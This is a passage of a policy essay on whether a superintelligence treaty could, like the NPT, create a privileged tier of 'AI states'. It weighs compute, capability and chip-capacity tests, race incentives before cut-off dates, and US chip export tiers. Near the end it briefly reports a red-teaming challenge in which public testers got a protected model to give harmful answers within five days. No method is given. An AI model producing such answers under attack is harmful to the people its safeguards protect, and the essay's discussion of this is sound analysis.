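An equal rule matters little if the states with the technology refuse it, as all nine nuclear-armed states have refused the 2017 prohibition treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. Both were still rejecting calls to slow down in September 2026, according to Mesazhi's Albanian-language report *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* (2026). Before his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is".

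MIRI answers that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a near miss or a surge of public support. It does not expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. In its scenario, the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and start tracking chips and research at home. They then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. Verifiable limits come later, and other countries join after that.

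The events of 2026 offer some support for this answer. The Hugging Face break-in in July was the sort of alarm MIRI had in mind, and by September the two governments had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which resembles an early step in the scenario. But neither government has committed to notifying the other of training runs, let alone limiting them. Even the governments most worried by the incident did not ask for limits, and the organisers of the Call chose not to request a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom. In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because his country wants to harness AI as well as guard against its risks. Support for a halt comes mainly from outside government, including from the more than 60 organisations and experts in Business and Human Rights Centre's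 *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

The frozen ranking might make a cap easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, since they would keep their best models, most of their chips and a veto over changes. The same terms would make a cap harder for India to accept, because it would have to stop its frontier development before catching up, and let American and Chinese inspectors approve its medium-sized models. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow the two powers, some reluctantly, because of the powers' influence and the access to chips they could offer.

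## Whether AI states could be defined by a date without starting a race to qualify

MIRI's draft has no clause that defines a privileged class of states. A treaty modelled more closely on the NPT would need one, with a qualifying test and a date. AI has no event as clear-cut as a nuclear explosion to serve as the test. Models improve gradually, and companies keep much of their training secret.

### What could replace the explosion

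Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which AI models need more scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the main thresholds: 10²⁶ FLOP in President Biden's executive order on AI, 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, and a training cost of $100 million in a California bill that the governor vetoed. The report observes that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold creates a sharp boundary, so a useful threshold is a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

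Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer compute to tests of what a model can do. Compute is a quantity that regulators can act on before a company finishes training a model. Tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

These arguments suit a regulator who can order a company to report its next training run. A treaty that sorted states by past runs would rely on compute figures that many companies have never published. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the missing figures. When it has no details of the training, it infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

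An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Epoch's best estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its range runs from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵, so GPT-4 may not have passed the European threshold. Epoch puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ in one list and 3.8 × 10²⁶ in another, and these figures fall on opposite sides of the American threshold.

A government that wanted to qualify could open its companies' records for inspectors to check. But compute measures the effort that went into a model rather than the result. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher than xAI's Grok 4 on Epoch's index of capabilities, although Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training and Grok 4 used 5.0 × 10²⁶. Both estimates are speculative, but if they are right, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would count Grok 4 and miss GPT-5. A state could also qualify by wasting compute on a mediocre model,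 whereas it could not fake a nuclear explosion by spending more money.

Measured capability avoids that problem and needs no access to company records, because anyone who can use a model can test it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number, but that number is also uncertain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, with a range from 139.8 to 153.2, and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8, so the index cannot show which is better. A score also depends on how much computation a model may use to work out each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing legal thresholds and finds that none imposes any duty based on this kind of computation.

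Respected measures of the same countries can also disagree. Epoch finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Stanford HAI, which publishes the annual AI Index, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and that the American lead was 2.7% in March 2026. A treaty that reserved its upper tier for states "at the frontier" would admit or exclude China depending on which measure the negotiators chose.

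The third candidate is computing capacity, meaning the chips a state holds, whether or not it has trained anything with them. Capacity is the easiest for outsiders to observe. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that satellites and electricity records reveal the largest data centres. Capacity also covers work that a test based on training runs would miss. Epoch AI found that final training runs used only a minority of the research and development computing at each of the three developers it examined, OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies.

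Capacity, though, shows only what a state could do. Running at 30% of their peak speed, an allowance Epoch often makes, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. A state would need only 0.6% of the world's stock to do this, since the United Nations University put that stock at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. A capacity test would therefore pick out a group like the eleven countries that observers in the 1960s thought could build a bomb, most of which never did. The world's stock has also grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a threshold set at a fixed number of chips would soon admit many more states.

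### Which state a model belongs to

Governments built and exploded nuclear devices, but companies build AI models, and one model can have ties to several countries. A treaty could credit a model to the state where the company is based, the state where the data centre stands, or the state of the company's owner.

Google DeepMind shows the difficulty of assigning a model to one country. The laboratory is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Epoch lists its models under both countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns each model to the country where its authors' main organisation is located. Poleg, a writer on technology and economics who charts each country's share of frontier training compute, divides a multinational model equally among its countries. Half of the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch estimates for DeepMind's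 Gemini 1.0 Ultra is still above the European threshold, so Britain would qualify under the equal split but not under an ownership rule.

Crediting the state where the data centre is located is easier to verify but produces odd results. An American company that built a large site in the Gulf could bring its host into the upper tier, even if no local engineer had worked on a model. If a Chinese company rented chips abroad, the credit would go to the country that housed them. Crediting the company's home state seems the least bad rule, because that state can license the company and inspect its records.

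### Three tests on three dates

The table below shows the results of three tests at the start of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The compute figures come from Epoch's published lists, including its table *Compute-intensive models*, and the scores come from Epoch's capabilities index. Each model counts for the state where its developer is based.

| Test | By 1 January 2024 | By 1 January 2025 | By 1 January 2026 |
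|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP | United States; Britain if Google DeepMind counts as British | The same, plus China, France and Saudi Arabia | No further state |
| A model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP | None | None | United States |
| A model that scores as well as GPT-4 | United States | United States, China and France; Britain through Google DeepMind | No further state |

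Epoch compiled its full list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025, so the last column could miss a newcomer from later that year. Epoch's index, which runs to December 2025, shows none.

Saudi Arabia qualifies under the 10²⁵ line because of one model, Metabrain, which the state oil company Aramco announced in March 2024. Epoch estimated the model's training compute at 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 5% above the line, by multiplying its reported 250 billion parameters by its 7 trillion units of training data and by six, the usual rule of thumb. Aramco never released the model, and it has no score on the capabilities index, so Saudi Arabia does not qualify under the third test. Canada does not qualify either, but only because Epoch's table gives no score for Command A, which the Canadian company Cohere released in March 2025.

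The 10²⁶ line has the opposite fault, because the United States would be alone in the upper tier and China would have no reason to sign. In Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), last updated that October, no model had passed the line. The first was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and the others that Epoch placed above it by the end of 2025 were also American.

A looser test would be whether a state has produced a "notable" model, a label that Stanford's AI Index assigns partly on researchers' judgement. China would have qualified at the first of the three dates, because it released 15 such models in 2023, according to Fudan University, which counts 61 from the United States. For 2025, Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* counts 50 American models, 31 Chinese, five South Korean and one each from Canada, France and Britain. The United Nations University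 gives 30 for China. South Korea is well ahead of France on this measure but meets none of the three tests in the table. Saudi Arabia meets one of those tests but is not among these six countries.

### How quickly a line loses its meaning

A state that first tested a nuclear bomb in 1964 still had a rare capability in 1974. AI capabilities become easier to reach much faster. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year as developers find better methods. If the original requirement is C and it falls by a factor of r each year, the requirement after t years is C/r^t.

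At the slowest rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP needs a ninth as much after two years, about 1.1 × 10²⁵. A state in the lower tier could then match that capability without approaching the compute threshold that defined it.

| Annual fall in the compute required | After one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
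| Fourteenfold | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years |

The middle rate comes from one comparison in Epoch's data. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a score of 125.8. In May 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V2, which scored 125.5 and used about 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a twenty-first of GPT-4's. The compute used to reach a similar score therefore fell roughly fourteenfold a year. One pair of models with uncertain scores is not enough to establish the rate, but it suggests that threefold is cautious. The last column uses 10²⁴ FLOP because that is the ceiling in MIRI's draft.

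Lower-tier states often would not need to train a model. Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. It also finds that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about as much, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. At the slowest rate of progress, seven months cuts the cost of matching a model by only about half, while downloading an equally good open-weight model costs almost nothing.

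In at least one case there was no lag. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. It scores 139.3 on Epoch's index and took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Grok-3, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, came out four weeks later and scores 138.7 in the version that Epoch tested. R1 spends extra computation on each answer, so its training compute understates the computation behind its score. Even so, when Grok-3 came out, any government could already download a model about as good as the one that would have put the United States in the upper tier. The US lead was wider by the end of 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

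Regulators usually respond to this decay by changing the threshold. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a full vote in Parliament, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a compute limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. This works for companies, which only gain or lose duties. If a treaty used the same threshold to classify states, each revision would admit some states or expel others, and a state's class would no longer depend on what it had done before a fixed date.

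### What the lower tier would have to give up

The NPT combines a narrow test for its nuclear-weapon States with a much wider ban for everyone else, and an AI treaty could do the same. It might define the privileged states by one training run before a certain date, but it would achieve little if it banned other states only from repeating that run.

At a minimum, the ban would need to cover:

- training any model above a capability limit, with a compute ceiling that regulators lower as methods improve;
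- adapting, enlarging or combining existing models in order to pass the same limit;
- receiving or downloading a model above the limit from any source;
- holding enough chips to run or improve such models on a large scale.

The second item matters because developers can get comparable abilities from existing models with far less compute than the original training took, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. The fourth might also slow the decay itself. Researchers need compute to find better methods, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) reasons that denying it to them may slow their progress. But discoveries made in the upper tier would still spread unless those states kept them secret.

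The third item would bind the upper tier more than the lower. Its members would have to stop their companies from publishing the parameters of powerful models, just as Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon States to hand over weapons. Most leading Chinese developers would have to stop releasing their models this way, as would American companies that publish open-weight models. Lower-tier governments would lose free access to models that their hospitals and universities already use, and most non-nuclear states gave up far less than that in 1968.

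### When a state would race

Suppose negotiators announced that any state with a qualifying model by a day in the following year would enter the upper tier. A government just below the line would compare two courses. If it carried on at its normal pace, it would have some chance p₀ of qualifying by the deadline. If it hurried, it would have a higher chance p₁ at an extra cost C. With V as the value of the status, hurrying pays when

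(p₁ − p₀) × V > C.

If a government thinks the status is worth €10 billion, and hurrying would raise its chance of qualifying from 20% to 70%, then hurrying is worth €5 billion. The government would hurry unless the extra cost was higher than that. If the deadline were only three weeks away, hurrying might raise its chance by one percentage point, worth €100 million, and would probably cost more than that.

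These quantities are all less favourable in AI than they were for nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A country without a bomb programme could not build a bomb in a year however much it spent, so for most states p₁ and p₀ were both close to zero. A training run takes weeks or months. According to *Compute-intensive models*, the French company Mistral reportedly spent less than €20 million on Mistral Large, which used just over 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same entry's chip rental price of €1.90 an hour, and with the earlier allowance for speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about €180 million. This leaves out staff and earlier research, but a government that wanted only to qualify could spend less on those.

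The stricter the limits on states without AI-state status, the more the status would matter, and the more reason governments would have to qualify before the cut-off date. Few would hurry if states without it only had to accept inspections, but many would if those states could not buy chips or download good models.

A company that trains a large model in a hurry may cut short its safety tests, and the harm could spread well beyond the state that ordered the rush. A government that considers only its own interests will therefore rush more often than is best for the world. The treaty would also increase the number of states with frontier developers before limiting it.

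### The 1996 test ban

The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature on 24 September 1996, according to the Arms Control Association. Governments knew roughly when to expect it, because the May 1995 agreement that made the NPT permanent called for a complete ban by 1996. France had stopped testing in 1992, but President Chirac announced a final series in June 1995, and France carried out six tests in the South Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996. China kept testing until 29 July 1996 and declared a halt the next day. France and China both signed the treaty on the day it opened.

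Neither country gained any status from these tests, because both had been nuclear-weapon States by definition since the treaty was drafted. They wanted data for new warheads and for computer simulations that would replace testing. In other respects the model fits well. The deadline was in sight, and both were almost certain to finish in time because they had devices and test sites ready. The main drawback was diplomatic, with protests across the Pacific and a boycott of French goods. Another test was worth more to them than to the United States, which had already carried out many more, had more data, and kept to its own halt on testing.

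India's 1998 tests are a weaker example, although some Indian strategists and foreign analysts have blamed the test ban for them. The ban could not enter into force until 44 named states, including India, had ratified it, and it allowed for a conference after three years to press any that had not. On this account, India expected growing pressure to sign and decided to test while it still could.

The argument explains India's behaviour in 1995 better than in 1998. In late 1995, while governments were still negotiating the ban, American satellites detected preparations at the Pokhran test site, and Prime Minister Rao held back after Washington objected. India declared in June 1996 that it would not sign, so the ban set no legal deadline for it. India tested in May 1998, less than two months after a new government took office under Vajpayee, whose party had promised to add nuclear weapons to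 India's arsenal. The treaty may have strengthened the case for testing, but the change of government better explains the timing. India was also not racing to be recognised as a nuclear-weapon state, since the NPT's list was already closed.

### The baseline years for HFCs

The closest precedent for an AI race is an environmental treaty, not a weapons treaty. In October 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), climate-warming gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Each country's allowance is a percentage of its own baseline, which depends mainly on how much it produced and consumed in certain years.

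Industrialised countries' baseline years were 2011 to 2013, which had already passed, so none of them could inflate their baseline. For China and most other developing countries, the baseline years were 2020 to 2022, then more than three years away. For India and a smaller group of countries, they are 2024 to 2026.

The future baseline rewards extra output. If a country in the first developing group produced one extra tonne in each of its three baseline years, its average would rise by a tonne. It could then produce an extra tonne a year from 2024 to 2028, 0.9 tonnes a year to 2034, 0.7 to 2039 and 0.5 to 2044, for a total of 16.4 tonnes over those years. Each extra tonne produced in the baseline years therefore adds about five and a half tonnes to the country's later allowance.

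Chinese manufacturers reportedly responded as the model predicts, expanding production and selling at very low prices during the baseline years to claim larger shares of the national quota. Demand for air conditioning was growing anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase was meant to win quota. The negotiators had also limited the incentive by tying part of each baseline to older figures, which nobody could change, for another group of chemicals.

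A country can increase its HFC output or training compute simply to reach a better position. The HFC rule gave credit for each additional tonne, while an AI threshold would give full privileges to states just above it and none to those just below. That would concentrate the race among the few states near the threshold and probably make it more intense among them.

### What a past date would fix in place

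If the cut-off date has already passed, a state cannot improve its chance of qualifying by hurrying, so it has no reason to race. The drafters of the NPT used such a date, and they could have moved it by months without changing which states qualified as nuclear-weapon states.

In AI, the list of qualifying countries changes within weeks. Under the 10²⁵ test, the United States qualified in March 2023. China followed on 17 January 2024 with GLM-4, a model from the company Zhipu, France on 26 February with Mistral Large, and Saudi Arabia on 4 March. A cut-off at New Year 2024 would exclude China by 17 days. To admit China but not France, negotiators would have to pick a date within a 40-day window. Everyone would know which countries each date admitted, so negotiators debating the date would in effect be debating which countries to admit.

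Even this order depends on guesswork, whereas in 1967 nobody had to estimate whether China had exploded a bomb. Epoch estimated 1.2 × 10²⁵ for GLM-4 by assuming that the model has 200 billion parameters, which Zhipu has not confirmed. With 160 billion, the same calculation gives 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below the line. China would then have qualified only in August 2024, with a later Zhipu model, after both France and Saudi Arabia.

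A capability test gives a slightly longer period, because DeepSeek matched GPT-4 on 7 May 2024 and Mistral did on 24 July. Britain's status would still be disputed. Neither period coincided with a diplomatic event comparable to the UN resolution that the United States cited to defend the 1967 date, so a date within either period would be hard to justify publicly except by which states it includes.

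A past date would also reward states for business decisions that their governments often had little part in. South Korea, with five notable models in 2025, would stay in the lower tier however much its industry later grew, because none of its companies had made a qualifying model by that date. On Epoch AI's projected trend, developers will have trained about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, some of them presumably in countries that a past date would exclude.

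Even a past date could start a race, because governments may learn that a cut-off is coming before they know the day. The American draft of 1965 left the date blank and set off no rush to test, but a bomb takes years to build. A rumour that an AI treaty would contain a cut-off might set off training runs, which take only weeks. To prevent this, the negotiators would have to choose a day earlier than the first public proposal for a cut-off, and state it in their first published draft.

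### The European Union's earlier models

The European Union's AI Act already contains a cut-off date, though it applies to models rather than states. Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under the act as adopted in 2024, a provider that had put a model on the market before that day has until 2 August 2027 to comply for that model. The act came into force a year before the cut-off, so companies had time to release a model early and gain up to two more years to comply.

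Epoch's release dates show no sign that developers rushed to beat the deadline. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. All three missed the deadline by less than a week. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think just before it, on 1 August, but one launch is weak evidence of a rush.

In the race model's terms, the chance of finishing in time was high and releasing a few days earlier probably had little downside, so the most likely explanation is that the prize was worth little. Companies replace their leading models within months, so a delay that applies only to a superseded model is of almost no use to them. Upper-tier status in a treaty would also cover a state's future models, so a government with a model nearly ready would have much more reason to finish it in time.

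## Whether fixed AI tiers would last

Suppose negotiators found a date that admitted both the United States and China, kept it secret until it had passed, and collected enough signatures. The treaty could entrench the leaders, as critics would expect, and also stabilise relations, as supporters would expect. It would entrench the leaders if their advantage grew larger or lasted longer than it would have without a treaty, and it would stabilise relations if governments kept their promises and had less reason to race, cheat or threaten one another.

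### Entrenching and stabilising

If the treaty entrenches the leaders, the gap between the tiers should grow, or at least stop shrinking. The simplest measure of that gap is how many months the best lower-tier model trails the best upper-tier one. Another is the upper tier's share of the world's AI chips. If the treaty brings stability, few states will give notice of withdrawal, inspectors will find few undeclared training runs, and members will rarely retaliate against each other.

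US chip controls on China aim to entrench the American lead and have done little for stability. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, so the controls have not visibly widened the gap, though it might have closed without them. They have also caused friction with China, whose foreign ministry spokesman called the tightened rules of November 2026 economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. The US–China channel for reporting AI incidents, by contrast, might add stability by preventing a dangerous misunderstanding, while leaving each country's position as it was.

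Entrenchment can also prevent an agreement from being reached. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

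On that reading, China would refuse a treaty that put the United States alone in the upper tier, but it might accept one that included both. That reasoning doesn't cover the other 190 or so countries, which signed the nuclear treaty mainly because of what it required of their neighbours. An AI treaty would have to give them a comparable reason to stay.

### The American tiers of January 2025

The nearest thing in law to AI tiers is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls sensitive exports, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), the rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere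 in the world, with exceptions that depended largely on which of three groups the buyer's country belonged to.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 17 countries and Taiwan, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea | No ceiling |
| Capped countries | About 120, including Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | A ceiling on purchases, though an order of fewer than about 1,700 Nvidia H100s needed only a notification |
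| Barred countries | Adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | None |

The counts come from Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs* and Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

A company's home country also affected where it could build data centres. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that American companies and some from allied countries could apply for a "universal" authorisation, a single approval to build almost anywhere outside the countries under a US arms embargo. A company from a capped country could apply only for a "national" authorisation, which covered specified locations.

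The rule also controlled the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, except open-weight models. No known model had reached that level when BIS wrote the rule.

BIS chose the allies by name and used no cut-off date, so governments had no deadline to race to beat. The rule still drew strong opposition from countries facing limits, according to *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The European Commission argued that all EU countries should be able to buy American chips without limits, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called these countries "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk". The list of allies included fewer than half of the EU's 27 members, so the rule split a single market into two classes of buyer.

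American companies were at least as hostile. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule signaled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. Ken Glueck of Oracle pointed out that Israel and Yemen were in the same group. Nvidia and AMD warned that capped countries would buy from China instead, and seven Republican senators made the same argument in a letter asking the Commerce Department to scrap the rule.

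The threat to buy Chinese chips gave the capped countries some leverage, which most non-nuclear states lacked in 1968. The threat was limited because Huawei's Ascend chips were reportedly worse at working together in large numbers, according to Capacity's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*.

The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, and within hours Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Saudi Arabia.

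The tiers therefore existed for four months and never took practical effect. This is weak evidence about a treaty, because a new president could not cancel one so easily and the governments that had signed it would give it some support. But it does show a source of opposition that the nuclear powers hardly faced, since the most effective critics were companies in the leading country that wanted to sell to the lower tier.

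### What replaced the tiers

BIS promised a replacement rule in May 2025 and took eighteen months to produce one. In the meantime it left the old rule in place but did not enforce it, so exporters were unsure which earlier controls still applied. On 31 May 2026 the bureau had to confirm that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed licences for advanced chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

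During those eighteen months Washington changed how it treated individual countries, starting with the barred group. Under BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the bureau began in January to review sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The law firm Pillsbury notes that shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States.

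In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the United Arab Emirates from two restricted country groups to a favoured one, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains. BIS cited the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to stop the diversion of American technology. The UAE's access to chips also rested on a 2025 agreement in which it reaffirmed a promise to invest matching sums in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

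The promotion lets UAE government agencies and eight American technology companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, got the same right for 270 days. By April 2027 they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. Other buyers in the country still need a licence, though BIS presumes approval.

Four months later BIS tightened controls on five countries. The rule it released on 16 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule also formally abolished the 2025 tiers and the controls on model parameters. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exports to about 45 countries now need a licence whoever the buyer is, so exports to most of the 120 capped countries no longer do.

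A buyer in the five countries is exempt if it is headquartered in the United States and its supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Local telecoms companies, research institutes and government AI projects that want to own chips are not exempt, according to an adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. Two companies building in the same Singapore business park could therefore face different rules because of where their parent companies are.

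The November rule also applies to data centres worldwide. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies based in China or other embargoed countries with more computing power than a set limit, which equals about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This part may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and that Congress has not passed a bill giving the bureau clear authority over it.

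Washington still ranks countries after dropping the three groups, but a country's rank is no longer fixed. One bureau promoted the UAE and demoted Singapore in the same half-year, without publishing a test that either country could have planned for. This approach is more flexible than the 1967 line but gives other governments less to rely on.

### What durability depends on

The United States and China have kept the top two places in the ranking since 2023, but the places below have changed within months. A country that wants to catch up has to build data centres. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, cites Epoch AI data in which the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-sized one allows twelve months. A government that already had the chips and the engineers could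 reach the upper tier's scale in a year, so a list fixed by date would soon leave out some capable states.

Chip controls could slow that down, but the existing ones have gaps. The Institute for Progress, an American research group, estimates that remote access through foreign data centres could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, the journalist Rimjhim Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that four Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. DePue made the claim in a social media post, so it deserves some caution.

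Chips mostly leak through countries in the middle of the ranking, and the controls depend on those countries' help. Nvidia booked 22 percent of its chip revenue in Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. After the November rule, Singapore's prime minister offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips, and Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply.

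Whether this cooperation lasts depends partly on China. Okun and Viterale warn in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that Beijing might retaliate against companies that follow the American rules. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry said that enforcing American restrictions on Huawei chips could break Chinese law. A treaty that put both China and the United States in the upper tier would remove this conflict, but one that put only the United States and its allies there would make it permanent.

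States in the upper tier have so far given little in return. The nuclear treaty at least promised disarmament and help with peaceful technology, whereas the United States mostly offers permission to buy chips. Finke argues that when members of an agreement cannot physically stop one another from training models, their main reason to comply is reputation. Reputation matters more if states with advanced AI keep trading profitably with those without it, and Finke is unsure that they will.

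The leaders would lose little by leaving the treaty, much less than most other countries. The United States could give notice and resume large training runs immediately because it would still have its chips, data centres and engineers. The equipment of a lower-tier country that relied on imported chips would become outdated. This difference does more to entrench the leaders than to make the treaty stable, because the states most able to wreck it would have the least to lose. Some researchers propose chips that require a cryptographic key held by the other signatories, so that any of them could halt another's AI work. If the leaders agreed to this, they too would have more to lose by leaving.

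Finke would let a state withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. The concern is that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up, and four months matches the fastest known construction time. The notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that two legal scholars compared.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could catch up, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That is a poor precedent because Japan gave notice less than thirteen years after the treaty was signed, not 24 as Finke states, and its notice ended the treaty for everyone.

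### Clauses that would let the tiers change

Finke compares how eight international arrangements, including the nuclear treaty and the Paris Agreement, provide for their own end. None has a provision for ending once it has achieved its purpose. The provisions mostly cover a member that wants to leave early.

Finke's criteria are meant for a cap on training compute that applies equally to the NATO countries and China, but they are useful for tiers as well. A good condition for relaxing the limits should track the real danger (accuracy), and everyone should be able to tell when it has been met (verifiability). It should also leave governments room to change their minds and have worked before. Finke ranks accuracy first and governments' freedom to change course second.

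A sunset clause would end the tiers on a stated date unless the parties renewed them. It would appeal to lower-tier governments that dislike a permanent ranking, and to leaders unsure what AI will look like in a few years. It is also the easiest clause to verify, and many treaties have one. Finke rates its accuracy as low because the date isn't tied to the danger. Companies confident that the limits will lapse could spend the last year buying chips and planning data centres, and lobbyists would know exactly when to press governments.

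The larger weakness of fixed tiers is that lower-tier states would have little bargaining power at renewal, as the non-nuclear states found in 1995. If the treaty also limited the AI leaders' own training, they might welcome a lapse and could demand better terms for renewing.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties rejected them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Five years is a long time for a tier defined by compute, because if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it will have fallen 243-fold by the first renewal. A two-year term would fit the pace of AI better, but governments would be renegotiating almost continuously.

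A graduation clause would give countries just below the line that have money or technical skill, such as South Korea, India and the UAE, a reason to stay in the treaty and meet its standards. The UAE's promotion in 2026 shows that a leading state will move a country up if it gets enough in return, but BIS made that decision at its own discretion. In a treaty, the parties would write the standard down in advance. For example, a state might have to open all its large data centres to inspectors and protect its models from theft.

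The clause would gradually enlarge the upper tier, which defenders of a closed list want to prevent. It would also need a test that governments could not game. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A state could therefore pass such a test and still have an unsafe model. A panel of experts could judge more carefully, but governments may disagree with the panel about which risks matter, and would resent losing the decision.

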